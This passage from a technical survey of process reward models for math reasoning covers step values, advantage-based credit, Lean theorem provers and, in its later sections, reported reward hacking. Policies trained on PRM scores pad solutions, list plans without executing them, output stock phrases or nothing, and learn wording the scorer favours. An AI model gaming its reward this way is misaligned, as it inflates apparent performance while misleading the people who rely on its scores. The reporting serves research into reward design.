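The policy gains nothing by taking detours just to abandon them, since it loses 0.15 when it enters one. Over a whole trace, the advantages add up to the final result (1 or 0) minus the chance of success at the start, regardless of the steps in between.

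### Choosing whose chances to measure

Setlur and colleagues reward progress in addition to the final answer, and measure it by a prover's chances of success. They train a further model, a process advantage verifier or PAV, to predict the prover's advantages. The policy then learns to maximise

chance of a right final answer + α × (sum of the steps' advantages for the prover)

where α sets how much progress counts. When training updates the policy, each step gets the credit

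Q for the policy + α × A for the prover

Using the policy as its own prover would have the same effect as raising the learning rate. Outcome training already reinforces a step according to its advantage, which is how much better the policy does after that step than it does on average from the same point. Adding α times the same advantage multiplies the expected update by 1 + α without changing its direction.

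The formula credits a step with its own advantage but not with the prover's later advantages. If it included those too, the intermediate values would cancel, leaving the final result minus the prover's chance of success before the step. That chance is the same whichever step the policy takes, so the prover would no longer affect which step training favours. MONA also credits an action only with the overseer's approval of that action, though for safety reasons.

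A prover can be too strong to distinguish useful steps from idle ones. Suppose a prover solves the problem from the earlier example 95% of the time, both before and after the useful substitution, because it can produce the substitution on its own. The idle rewriting also leaves its success rate at 95%, so both steps get an advantage of zero. A prover that is too weak also gives both steps an advantage of zero, because it fails before and after either one.

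One way to get a stronger prover is to give the policy K attempts and count a success if any of them is right. If a single attempt succeeds with probability Q, this best-of-K prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − Q)^K. The table below shows the advantage of a helpful step on two problems, calculated with this formula. The step raises the chance that a single attempt succeeds from 0.20 to 0.55 on the easier problem and from 0.01 to 0.03 on the harder one.

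| Attempts (K) | Advantage on the easier problem | Advantage on the harder problem |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| 32 | less than 0.001 | 0.35 |

With 32 attempts, the prover is the best of the three on the harder problem but useless on the easier one, which it nearly always solves anyway, so the right prover strength depends on the problem.

Setlur and colleagues prove more generally that a prover helps most when its advantages vary widely among the steps the policy might take, provided it doesn't rank those steps too differently from the policy. The second condition matters because a prover might succeed by a method the policy can't carry out. It would then reward steps towards that method, and the policy would get stuck.

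### What rewarding progress achieved

Setlur and colleagues tested their method on MATH with Google's Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 or 27 billion parameters. Beam search with PAVs was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an ORM, and reached the same accuracy with 1.5 to 5 times less computation. For the smallest policy, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. The 27-billion-parameter model did better with the 9-billion-parameter model as its prover than when it acted as its own prover.

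In reinforcement learning, adding the prover's advantages to outcome rewards raised accuracy by more than 6% and made training five to six times more sample-efficient. Earlier attempts to use automatic step labels had gained only 1% or 2%. The smallest model was the best prover for both policies the team trained, even though they soon overtook it, so a policy can learn from a prover without imitating it.

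The original model failed some problems in all 256 attempts, and the trained policy also solved many more of these than a policy trained on outcomes did. Setlur and colleagues attribute this to better exploration. Outcome training penalizes every step of a failed attempt, whereas advantages can reward a good opening even if the policy makes a mistake later. This is encouraging evidence that the method teaches something about approaches, but the evidence is still only that the policy got more right answers. The team didn't examine what the policy tried first or when it changed direction.

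In *STEPWISER*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on judges, models that reason in writing before giving a verdict on a passage. They sampled 16 continuations after each passage and compared hard labels with labels for progress. They point out that a hard label can't distinguish a step that raises the chance of success from 10% to 50% from one that lowers it from 60% to 55%. On ProcessBench, a 7-billion-parameter judge scored 61.9 when trained on labels from Setlur and colleagues' formula and 53.8 when trained on hard labels. A 1.5-billion-parameter judge did slightly better with hard labels.

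However, ProcessBench only tests whether a model can find errors. The higher score shows that a drop in the success rate is a good sign of a mistake, but it doesn't show that the judge can recognise a promising step. The judge's instructions also asked whether the passage contained errors, although the labels recorded progress. Without a judge, the policy solved 73.3% of the test problems. When Xiong and colleagues had the larger judge reject passages and the policy rewrite them, the policy solved 77.5% with hard labels and 78.3% or 79.0% with two kinds of progress label.

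### Rare successes and missing answers

The choice of approach matters most on hard problems, where the estimates are least reliable. If the true success rate from some point is 5%, all eight sampled continuations will fail 66% of the time, and the step leading to that point will look hopeless. Simplifying tan 100° + 4 sin 100° is harder still. Suppose, as before, that combining the terms into one fraction raises a model's chances twentyfold, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. Eight continuations from the fraction will still all fail 85% of the time, so the step will usually look no better than the bare question.

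When success is more common, the difficulty is random error. At a true rate of 50%, eight continuations give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5 / 8), or about 0.18. An advantage is the difference between two such estimates, so its standard error is about 0.25. The idle rewriting from the earlier example changes nothing, but it will appear to raise the success rate 37% of the time. Reducing the standard error of each estimate to 0.05 would take 100 continuations per step, or 3,000 for a trace of 30 steps.

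Searching for the highest score makes these errors worse. If a policy proposes ten steps that each leave it a 20% chance of success, and a program tests each step with eight continuations, the luckiest step will on average appear to have about a 43% chance. *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) shows that, similarly, the deeper a PRM-guided search goes, the more likely it is that some hopeless partial solution has a misleadingly high score. The paper's search method allows for plausible errors in the scores so that one outlier doesn't exclude the alternatives, which improved results by 17% to 35% on average.

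Better estimates take a lot of computing. With the larger model, Xiong and colleagues needed about 14 days on eight A100 GPUs to label solutions to 40,000 problems. They didn't attempt the long traces of current reasoning models, which often have more than 150 steps. They also left out every problem that the policy had solved in all 16 attempts or in none. This saves computing, because continuations rarely reveal much about such problems. But the problems a policy never solves are often the ones where it most needs a different approach.

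Other researchers try to get more out of noisy labels. *SCAN* (2025) treats the task as learning from unreliable data. *From Static to Dynamic* (2025) adapts its sampling and trains a PRM on the success rates, giving less weight to rates near 0.5 because they are uncertain. This weighting makes sense if the success rate is a proxy for whether the step is correct, since that is a yes-or-no question. But if the rate is meant to measure the step's promise, 0.5 may be an accurate value.

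None of this helps with research problems, which have no answer key. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, Son, Yang and colleagues (2026) instead score a candidate solution to a hard problem by how often a model shown that solution correctly answers related problems with known answers. For example, the hard problem may ask for a number associated with one symmetry group, and a related problem may ask for the same quantity for another group. A solution with the right idea should help with both. When GPT-OSS-120B ranked candidates this way, its first choice was correct 76.3% of the time, compared with 67.2% when it judged them directly.

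The method scores whole solutions, but researchers could perhaps use it to test whether a sketch of an approach helps with related problems. This would be much closer to a mathematician's judgement of an approach than checking a solution line by line. Finding the related problems is difficult. In this study, mathematicians who knew the solutions wrote the problems, choosing variants that become straightforward to anyone who understands the original. For an open problem, nobody knows which easier problems the same idea would solve.

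### Predicting value without continuations

Trainers can avoid sampling by teaching a model to predict the chance of success. In *AutoPSV*, Lu, Dou and colleagues (2024) trained a model on final answers and had it estimate this chance after every step. They labelled a step wrong if the estimate fell by at least half. On primary-school problems, this method caught 90% of arithmetic errors, and 85% of the steps it flagged were wrong. But a model can learn to detect arithmetic errors without learning which of several correct steps is best.

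In *VinePPO*, Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024) tested that ability directly in PPO, a common reinforcement learning method that trains a second network, the value network, to predict the policy's chances of success as it writes. From one point in a solution, they sampled five possible next steps and used 256 continuations per step to find the best. For most of training, the value network picked that step about one time in five, as random guessing would.

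By a standard measure, the same networks accounted for 70% to 90% of the variation in results. These findings are compatible, because a network can predict results well by recognising which problems are easy, even if it can't identify a good next step in any of them. A high score for predicting success is therefore weak evidence of judgement. The networks also became less accurate later in a solution. Kazemnejad and colleagues suspect that they had memorised how solutions usually begin and handled the more varied later steps poorly.

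The paper's own method, VinePPO, replaces the value network with estimates from nine continuations sampled from each step. It identified the best of the five steps much more reliably than the value network did, and policies trained with it solved more problems than those trained with PPO or with methods that give every step the same credit. Although each round of training took longer, VinePPO matched PPO's best accuracy in as little as a third of the time. Fewer continuations also worked, though less well.

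VinePPO gives a more accurate estimate of the policy's own advantages, which outcome training already relies on. This is consistent with Setlur and colleagues' claim that these advantages add nothing as a second reward, because VinePPO doesn't use them that way.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps had almost no effect on the policy's chances of success. This fits the idea that a few decisions matter far more than the rest. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) suggests, for example, that choosing the lemmas for a proof may deserve more credit than words needed only for grammar. But a large advantage shows only that a step mattered to this policy. The step may be a clever choice of approach, or a correct calculation that the policy usually gets wrong.

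### Steps that a solver later corrects or abandons

Zhang and colleagues compared PRMs trained on labels from three sources: eight continuations per step, a language model that checked each step, and the human labels in PRM800K. The table gives the PRMs' scores on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Training examples | Overall | Primary-school problems | Olympiad problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuations | 860,000 | 40.1 | 74.0 | 19.4 |
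| Model checking each step | 860,000 | 46.5 | 60.9 | 39.4 |
| People | 264,000 | 56.5 | 68.2 | 50.7 |

Continuations gave the best labels on primary-school problems, probably because a model that keeps failing is usually continuing from an error. On olympiad problems, the model often fails even after a correct step, so failure is much weaker evidence of an error. Zhang and colleagues got better results by keeping only the solutions where the continuations and a model that checked the steps agreed on where the first error was, which left about 40% of the data.

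Multiplying step scores, as Lightman and colleagues did, makes little sense for a PRM trained on continuations, because each score already estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed. Zhang and colleagues found that using the last step's score works better. But the last step usually contains the answer, so a PRM used this way works much like an ORM.

Zhang and colleagues call the labels inaccurate because they don't match whether the steps are correct. By this standard, continuations mislabel a correct step if the model always fails after it. But if the model really can't get any further from that step, a value near zero is an accurate measure of its promise and may be a good reason to go back. Their results show that continuations are a poor way to check steps, but ProcessBench can't be used to test how well continuations measure promise.

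The two standards diverge further when models correct themselves. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* that the correctness of a step can't depend on which model continues from it. They found that only 61% to 67% of hard labels matched human ones, with no consistent improvement from larger models. One cause was that a model sometimes corrects a mistake and still reaches the answer, which gives the false step a positive label. So they had another model read the successful continuations, and they counted any that had succeeded by explicitly correcting the step as failures for that step. This raised label accuracy to as much as 71%.

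That rule improves labels for correctness but distorts labels for value, because a policy that usually catches a certain mistake does have a good chance of success after making it. The rule also doesn't cover correct steps that don't help solve the problem. A solver who rewrites sin 100° as 2 sin 50° cos 50° and then goes back hasn't corrected a mistake, so a later success by another route still counts in favour of the rewriting step.

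*The Weakest Link Tells It All* raises a similar objection to continuations, that a step's score depends on what comes after it. It instead treats a partial solution as wrong from the first false step onwards. Its main analysis assumes that solvers never correct themselves, and an appendix extends it to backtracking. Advantages can handle backtracking without an extension, because a false step that lowers the chance of success gets a negative advantage and a correction that restores it gets a positive one.

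### Promise for whom?

Continuations measure a solver's chance of success rather than the merits of an approach, because the solver can abandon the approach. The better the solver is at abandoning bad approaches, the harder it is to identify them from its success rate. Even the move to 50° looks harmless if the solver immediately discards it. To assess the approach itself, researchers would have to make the solver stay with it, as Petrov and colleagues do when they instruct a model to use a particular technique.

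Expert judgement also depends partly on who is solving the problem. In DeFranco's triangle problem, the law of cosines gives a short proof, but a mathematician who has forgotten it does better to start from the law of sines. A coach has to consider what a particular student can do, just as a prover has to suit the policy. A teacher who asked only whether she could finish from a student's line would approve almost anything, like the prover that succeeds 95% of the time from any step.

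But mathematicians also make judgements that hold for every solver. If someone finds a counterexample to a lemma, nobody can prove a theorem by proving that lemma first. When Dr. G crossed out his semigroup proof because he had no identity element, he had found a gap that would have stopped anyone taking that route. Eight failed continuations don't show whether an approach is impossible or merely too hard for the model that tried it. An expert would drop an approach they knew was impossible, but might learn a new technique if that was all they lacked.

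## Step values where a machine checks every step

When a model keeps failing after a step, the step may be invalid, or it may be valid but not lead to a proof the model can find. Proof assistants rule out the first possibility. In Lean, a widely used proof assistant, people write proofs in a formal language, and software checks every step and rejects invalid ones. A learned score therefore only needs to measure how promising a valid step is.

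### Two legal tactics

Each point in a Lean proof has a proof state, which lists the facts the solver may use and the goals still to prove. A tactic is a command that changes the state, for example by applying a known theorem.

Suppose the goal is to show that for every whole number n there is a prime larger than n. One tactic defines p as the smallest prime factor of n! + 1. The remaining proof that p is larger than n is short, because if p were at most n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, and therefore 1. Another tactic starts an induction on n, which leaves two goals. The first, finding a prime larger than 0, is trivial. The second is to find a prime larger than n + 1, given a prime larger than n. If the given prime is n + 1, it doesn't help, and the solver still has to solve the original problem.

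Lean accepts both tactics, so a prover has to search to determine which one helps. It builds a search tree in which each node is a proof state and each branch is a tactic. The policy proposes tactics for a state, Lean runs them, and the program adds the resulting states to the tree and picks one to expand next. Unlike beam search, this search can return to any earlier state, so a bad score may delay a proof without ruling it out.

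Valid tactics often achieve nothing. In one run described in *NanoProof* (Kripner and Straka, 2026), 18% of the prover's otherwise valid tactics led back to a goal it had already encountered on the same path. A fixed rule was enough to discard these. The program also shortened 59% of finished proofs longer than one tactic by deleting tactics.

### Estimating how far a proof has to go

A prover can rank states without extra training by using the policy's own probabilities. OpenAI's GPT-f (2020) could expand the state whose tactics so far had the highest combined probability. OpenAI also trained it on the outcomes of earlier searches to predict whether a search would prove a given goal. Meta's HyperTree Proof Search (2022) relied on the same kind of prediction. It multiplied the estimated chances of success when a tactic left several goals, because a proof needs all of them. These predictions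 estimate value as the chance that the prover's own search will succeed.

In *LeanProgress*, George, Huang and colleagues (2025) instead predicted the number of remaining steps. They ran an existing prover, kept the shortest proof it found for each theorem, and labelled every state in that proof with the number of steps left. They kept only 1% of the data from proofs of up to five steps because these proofs would otherwise have dominated the training.

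The resulting model predicted exactly the right number of steps 75.8% of the time when it could see the tactics used so far, and 62.5% of the time from the state alone. With the tactics, its average error was 3.15 steps, so its wrong predictions were off by about 13 steps on average. In principle, the shortest way to finish from a state doesn't depend on how the solver got there. George and colleagues suggest that the earlier tactics help because they reveal the strategy. If so, the model is partly predicting what a particular solver will do next, and how promising a state is depends on the solver in Lean too.

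During search, the team gave this prediction 20% of the weight and the policy's probabilities 80%. The prover then solved 45.2% of test theorems from Mathlib, against 41.4% without the prediction. With the prediction alone, it solved only 18.5%. One likely reason is that all the training data came from successful proofs. Without examples of dead ends, the model couldn't learn to recognise them and would predict a plausible number of remaining steps for them too.

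Google DeepMind's AlphaProof also estimates how many steps are left. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) defines its value by the number of tactics in the longest branch of the remaining proof. For the induction on n, that number would depend only on the hard goal, not the trivial one. This definition also encourages the prover to split goals into parts of similar difficulty.

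The same network proposes tactics and estimates how many steps remain. It learned first from human proofs in Mathlib, then from proofs and disproofs that AlphaProof found while working through about 80 million formal statements. The team left failed attempts out of the training data, so these estimates, too, are based only on states that led to a complete proof or disproof.

At each state, the search follows the tactic with the highest total of

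0.99^(n − 1) + a bonus for likely tactics that the search has rarely tried

where n is the estimated number of tactics needed to prove the current goal by that route. An estimate of 10 gives 0.91 and an estimate of 50 gives 0.61. When a tactic has left several goals, the search favours the one that looks hardest. In the prime example, it would soon turn to the second goal of the induction and could discover early that the induction hadn't helped.

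AlphaProof proved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, and together with a geometry system it reached the silver-medal standard. During training, the amount of search it needed to solve a given share of past olympiad problems fell sharply. The network had clearly become better at guiding the search, but its proposals and its estimates improved together, so the reduction in search doesn't show how much the estimates contributed.

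### Provers that manage without a learned value

Several strong provers don't score states with a trained value function. BFS-Prover ranks states by the policy's probabilities. Others write a whole proof at once and check it at the end, sometimes using Lean's error messages to revise it. The table gives results on miniF2F, a benchmark of formalised competition problems, reported by Kripner and Straka and by Hubert and colleagues.

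| Prover | Learned value for states? | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| HyperTree Proof Search | Yes | 41.0% |
| NanoProof | Yes | 50.8% |
| BFS-Prover | No | 72.95% |
| Goedel-Prover-V2 (whole proofs) | No | 88.1% |
| AlphaProof, two minutes on one chip | Yes | 96.3% |
| Seed-Prover (whole proofs) | No | 99.6% |

The table shows that a prover can do very well without a learned value. It doesn't show that a learned value is useless, because the systems differ enormously in size and computing power. The initial training of BFS-Prover's underlying language model used about a thousand times as much computing power as everything NanoProof did. NanoProof's developers lacked the computing power to test their prover without its value. They consider it an open question whether the simple search that worked for BFS-Prover would also beat a search that handles each goal separately and uses a trained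 value.

*VERITAS* (2026) reports a direct test, although its critic judges whole theorems instead of individual states or approaches. After some first attempts have failed, the critic, a language model, estimates the chance that a search will succeed. If the estimate is below 10%, the search may expand only two states instead of ten. Removing the critic raised the cost of the search by 41% with Claude Haiku 5.5 and by 26% with GPT-6 Luna, but the provers then solved one and five more theorems respectively, out of totals above 200. The critic therefore saved money but limited searches slightly too often.

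Other recent systems still score states or subgoals. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026), a language model rates each proposed subgoal five times and the program averages the ratings, so a promising subgoal can get a high score before any proof of it compiles. *Compile to Compress* (2026) trains a value function on pairs of states in which one is preferred, then samples states with probability proportional to the exponential of their scores. Every state keeps some chance of being picked, which protects the search against a bad estimate.

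Provers without a separate value may lose little because their policies already capture much of the same judgement. A policy that has learned from successful proofs gives high probability to tactics that tend to work, rather than to all legal ones. In George and colleagues' experiment, those probabilities alone were more than twice as effective as the predicted number of steps alone. Checking a tactic also takes little compute, and a prover that can test thousands of them has less need to predict which will work. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) notes that general-purpose models with access to Lean, but no additional training, now compete with specialised provers.

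### Using Lean to label written steps

Lean's verdicts can also serve as step labels, but these labels again record whether a step is valid. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) uses the verdicts to reward individual tactics during training. Its analysis assumes that the ideal value rises with each valid step and drops to zero at the first error. Under that assumption, a valid but needless induction counts as progress. Even so, training was steadier and produced better results than when only finished proofs earned a reward.

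*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) applies Lean to proofs in ordinary language. Claude models wrote each step twice, once as a sentence and once in Lean, without seeing whether the Lean version worked. Steps before the first one that fails in Lean count as correct, and the failing step and all later ones count as incorrect. A second model reads the error message and tries to separate mathematical mistakes from problems with the formal language. This produced 152,005 labelled steps without human annotators.

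These labels are good for teaching a model to check proofs. A small model trained on them labelled every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, against 60.3% for the same model trained on PRM800K. It also did better on Hard2Verify, but worse on ProcessBench. When it chose among 16 attempts at each olympiad-level problem, it picked a correct proof 35.9% of the time, only slightly above the 32.4% expected by chance.

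The labels are less exact than Lean's own checks. In an early audit, another model found no error in 20 of 47 proofs that the method had marked as wrong. The team then removed the kinds of failure that came mostly from the formal language. But in the two largest remaining classes of mathematical error, the auditing model had judged 26 of 60 flagged steps to be sound.

One proof in the test set shows how far these labels are from measuring promise. After 18 valid steps, it ends with "Let S denote the sum of all the a_i". This last step is labelled "incorrect" because the argument ends before reaching its conclusion, but a definition can't be false, and this one might have been useful. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues could get closer to measuring promise with the data they already have, by counting the steps that remain in each complete proof and removing the redundant ones, as NanoProof does.

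### Grading moves against a perfect planner

To get exact labels that go beyond validity, Pisano and Navigli (2026), in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning*, turned to puzzles. In one, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks. In another, a robot pushes boxes around a grid. A planner, which is a program that finds a shortest solution, makes it possible to grade every move:

| Effect of the move | Label |
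|---|---|
| Breaks the rules | 0 |
| Makes the goal unreachable | 0.25 |
| Makes it necessary to return to an earlier position | 0.5 |
| Is legal but not part of any shortest solution | 0.75 |
| Is part of a shortest solution | 1 |

Only the lowest label marks a move as invalid. The other four grade legal moves by their consequences, which correctness labels don't do. But they don't measure the distance to the goal. A move on a shortest solution gets 1 whether the goal is one move away or fourteen, and a wasteful move gets 0.75 however many moves it wastes. The labels are therefore closer to advantage than to value.

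Values based on the length of the remaining solution also avoid a problem that Setlur and colleagues found with strong provers. A perfect planner succeeds equally often after a useful move and a wasted one, but its shortest solution is longer after the wasted move. AlphaProof's count of remaining tactics has the same advantage over a probability of success.

However, the labels cover little of what Schoenfeld called control. After grading several random moves, the program always continues with the best one. Every bad move in the data is therefore a single departure from a perfect solution, and a PRM's training data has no examples of a solver who is five moves into a poor approach and has to decide whether to turn back.

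Adding the puzzle data to PRM800K raised a PRM's average score on ProcessBench from 60.6 to 62.9, and adding it to Math-Shepherd's data raised the score from 30.4 to 44.0. But ProcessBench measures how well a model finds errors, and even on the puzzles the PRMs were tested on finding the first wrong move. Pisano and Navigli suspect that the PRMs improved because planning problems state explicitly what each action requires, which teaches a model to check conditions. If so, the useful part of the labels was the part that marks whether a move is valid. To test whether a PRM can judge promise, researchers could have it choose between two legal moves in an unfamiliar puzzle.

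### Before the first tactic

A value function can score a proof state only after the state has been written down. If a tactic introduces a lemma, it leaves one goal to prove the lemma and another to use it, and the value function can rate both. But the policy or another model has to propose the lemma first. According to Kripner and Straka, adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a planner to break theorems into intermediate claims raised the largest version of BFS-Prover-V2 from 86.1% to 95.1% on miniF2F.

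AlphaProof also got help at this stage from people, who translated the 2024 olympiad problems into Lean. Where a problem asked for an answer as well as a proof, a Gemini model suggested hundreds of candidates, and AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones. For the hardest problems, Gemini wrote hundreds of thousands of variants, including simplifications, generalisations, analogies and possible lemmas, and AlphaProof trained on them for days. With the largest compute budget, this training raised its success rate on past olympiad problems to 58.3%, from 43.7% with 12 hours of search.

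Working on these variants resembles following Pólya's advice to try a related problem. AlphaProof works on so many variants, far more than a mathematician could, that it largely avoids having to choose among such strategies.

Hubert and colleagues report that even with this help, AlphaProof solved only 20.3% of past olympiad problems in combinatorics, compared with 72.6% in algebra and 75.7% in number theory. One possible reason is that combinatorics depends more on finding a new way to describe the situation. In the Mini-Polymath problem about the turning line, for example, the key is to count the points on each side of the line, which the problem statement doesn't mention. Another possible reason is that the program translating problems into Lean was much less reliable in combinatorics, which gave AlphaProof poorer training material.

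Olympiad problems also use a fixed set of concepts, but Hubert and colleagues point out that research keeps adding new ones. A good definition may make the first proof that uses it longer and many later proofs shorter. If steps are valued by the number of tactics left in that first proof, adding the definition would count as a step backwards.

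## What models learn when trained to maximise step scores

Lean accepts a step only if it is valid, however well it is written, whereas a PRM that scores steps written in ordinary language overrates some of them. This does limited damage when the PRM only ranks solutions, because the policy rarely writes the steps that the PRM overrates most. When the policy trains on the PRM's scores, it learns to write those steps more often.

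A small calculation shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a policy writes a stock phrase instead of a solution once in 10,000 attempts, and a PRM scores the phrase 1.0 and ordinary solutions 0.6. Choosing the best of 16 attempts would turn up the phrase on about one problem in 600. In training, developers usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the original model. The policy that does best under this rule writes each response with a probability proportional to

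original probability × exp(score / β)

where β sets the size of the penalty. If β is 0.05, the phrase makes up 23% of all responses. If β is 0.03, it makes up 98%.

Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, observed a similar failure with a PRM that ranked solutions well. Their PRM, trained on PRM800K, slightly beat the best earlier score on ProcessBench. When it chose among 1,024 solutions to each MATH problem, it was right 62.6% of the time, against 57.4% for the most common answer. But when they trained a 7-billion-parameter policy to maximise the sum of the PRM's step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. By update 80, the policy's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5% to about 30%.

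The decline can also be slower. *Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (2025) describes a run in which the process reward kept rising while the success rate peaked and then fell. One suggested cause is that the policy drifts away from the kind of text the PRM was trained on. If so, a PRM's accuracy on the original policy's solutions is a poor guide to its accuracy later in training.

### Four ways to earn a high score

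A model can raise its total step score by padding a solution with needless steps. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment that rewarded a small policy for right answers and added a PRM's score for every step. When asked for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35, …, the trained policy wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" and "Find known numbers", which the PRM scored at 0.98 and 0.97. It later wrote single words such as "nothing", which still scored 0.13. The total reward was about 146, while a right answer was worth 5. The policy's accuracy on MATH was 24.9% before training and 30.6% after training with the answer reward alone. With the step scores added, it was 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data.

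The PRM was wrong to give "nothing" a positive score, but a perfect PRM of the same kind would also have encouraged padding. Gao and colleagues had labelled a step good if any of eight continuations from it reached the answer, as *Math-Shepherd* does. When the chance of success is 0.55, every needless line correctly scores 0.55, so a policy rewarded with the sum of the step scores gains by adding more such lines. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) also reports that rewards rose quickly as policies repeated themselves and became less accurate.

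A policy can also announce plans without carrying them out. One of Cheng and colleagues' policies had to compute

1/cos² 10° + 1/sin² 20° + 1/sin² 40°

It listed seven steps, such as converting cotangents to tangents, and ended by proposing to add up the results, without having calculated any. One of the seven steps does mention an idea that works, which is to use an identity for tan 3x. Since cos 10° equals sin 80°, the sum is 3 + cot² 20° + cot² 40° + cot² 80°. Tripling any of these three angles gives an angle whose tangent squared is 3, so the identity shows that tan² 20°, tan² 40° and tan² 80° are the roots of

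u³ − 33u² + 27u − 3 = 0

The reciprocals of the roots sum to 27/3 = 9, so the answer is 12. A mathematician might well call that step promising, but the policy listed it among six others without indicating which one mattered.

A policy can also get high step scores by writing too little to be wrong. When Cheng and colleagues used only PRM scores as the reward, their policies eventually produced responses such as "Thank you." and "Happy Birthday.", or nothing. A PRM of this type scores each line using only the text up to that point, so the score can't reflect that no solution follows. Gadetsky and colleagues found that one PRM gave high scores to empty or nonsensical responses. With their unsupervised PRM, the policy learned to write a single step and stop. With a third PRM, it put its whole solution into one long step, which left only one step to score.

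The last pattern, an elaborate but flawed argument, is the hardest to spot. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give an example in which a model had to find the largest possible value of

(wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²)

for positive numbers. The model assumed that all four numbers were equal, applied plausible inequalities and arrived at 3/4. The PRM scored this solution at 0.736, above the average of 0.643 for wrong solutions to the problem. Trying one special case would have exposed the mistake, since w = z = 1 and x = y = 2 gives 8/10. The true maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81.

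### How much of the gain is style

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested PRMs from two developers, Skywork and Qwen. Skywork's PRMs estimate the chance of success and Qwen's looks for the first error, so the comparison covers both value and correctness. The researchers had GPT-4o alter ProcessBench solutions or their questions, and measured the average change in score.

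| Change | Qwen's PRM | Skywork's PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording the solution | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Changing the numbers in the question | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Inserting a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Removing the question | −0.07 | −0.20 |

Rewording barely changed the scores, as one would hope. The two PRMs missed different kinds of corruption, and Skywork's often failed to detect false assumptions, though some of these may have been harmless. In the printed example, a solution suddenly assumes that two numbers are greater than 20 and then continues as before. The paper is also inconsistent about solutions paired with an unrelated question. According to its text, Skywork's PRM detected the mismatch and Qwen's mostly didn't, but its averages show a larger drop in score for Qwen's.

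Tiwari and colleagues then trained a policy with 1.5 billion parameters on problems from AIME, an American competition for strong high school students, using only PRM scores as the reward. With Skywork's PRM, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With Qwen's, the score reached 1.0 within 100 updates and accuracy fell to zero, because the policy had learned to answer every problem with "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step."

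To find out what Skywork's PRM had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics. The average score had risen from 0.246 for the original policy to 0.641 for the trained one. Rewording lowered the trained policy's average to 0.472, so 43% of the gain depended on the wording.

This does not necessarily contradict the finding that rewording hardly affects scores, because that test used ordinary solutions, whereas here training had pushed the policy towards whatever wording this PRM scored highly. (The earlier test also used a larger Skywork PRM.) A PRM's scores can therefore seem unaffected by style until a policy is trained against it.

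Accuracy hardly changed, so the other 57% wasn't necessarily better reasoning. Rewording also preserves much of what makes a solution look expert, such as the order of its steps and the methods it mentions. The 43% is an estimate of how much depended on wording in one run with one PRM, and style in a broader sense may account for more.

The low accuracy with Skywork's PRM may mean that training failed to help, rather than that it did harm. AIME has 30 problems a year, so 3% to 4% is about one problem. Tiwari and colleagues don't report how many the policy solved before training. Cheng and colleagues measured 13.3% on the 2024 problems for a model of the same size that specialised in mathematics, and Rezaei Ravari and colleagues measured 8.7% after training the same model on answers alone. Tiwari and colleagues' general-purpose model probably started lower, perhaps not far above one problem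 in 30.

The problems were also so difficult that the policy produced few good solutions for any reward to reinforce, and there was no comparison run that rewarded right answers. Difficulty can't explain the failure of the run with Qwen's PRM, since its one-sentence response would fail on any problem. Gao and colleagues also saw severe hacking on the easier MATH problems. But the paper's conclusion that PRMs are "fluency detectors" is too strong, given how much changing the numbers affected the scores from Qwen's PRM.

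### Developers who gave up on step rewards

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried PRMs early in developing DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model it released in January 2025, but dropped them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs the project's decisions, lists the developers' reasons. They found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. They also wrote that a learned process reward "inevitably leads to reward hacking" and that having to retrain it complicates the work. They instead trained an early version, R1-Zero, with fixed rules that checked the answer and the format. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the developers also saw hacking with a reward model that scored helpfulness, and that this hacking could make the model being trained worse at complex reasoning.

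Defining a step is easier in competition mathematics than in general reasoning, so that objection has less force here. The prediction of reward hacking fits what happened when Cheng and colleagues trained policies on PRM scores alone. But the prediction comes from one company's account of an attempt it abandoned early, and "inevitably" is too strong for training that also uses answers.

Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, also tried many process rewards and found none that gave a useful signal for any model or task. They trained three small models on artificial problems, such as working out the price of a dish from a list of comparisons with other dishes. They made about half the problems unanswerable by removing or altering a necessary fact. They divided the reasoning into steps in several ways and rewarded the steps using a language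 model's verdicts, the correctness of intermediate values, or measures based on the model's uncertainty. Adding a correct solution to each group of attempts worked much better, raising one model's accuracy on the price problems to 99% from the 50% it had reached by always answering "Unknown".

None of these rewards came from a trained PRM, and Liu and colleagues describe them in a short appendix without figures, so the results are weak evidence about PRMs. The attempt to reward correct intermediate values is still informative, because it didn't depend on a learned scorer that the policy could fool. It may have failed because the researchers had added irrelevant comparisons, so a model could work out many prices correctly without getting closer to the one it needed.

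### Scoring a trace by its weakest step

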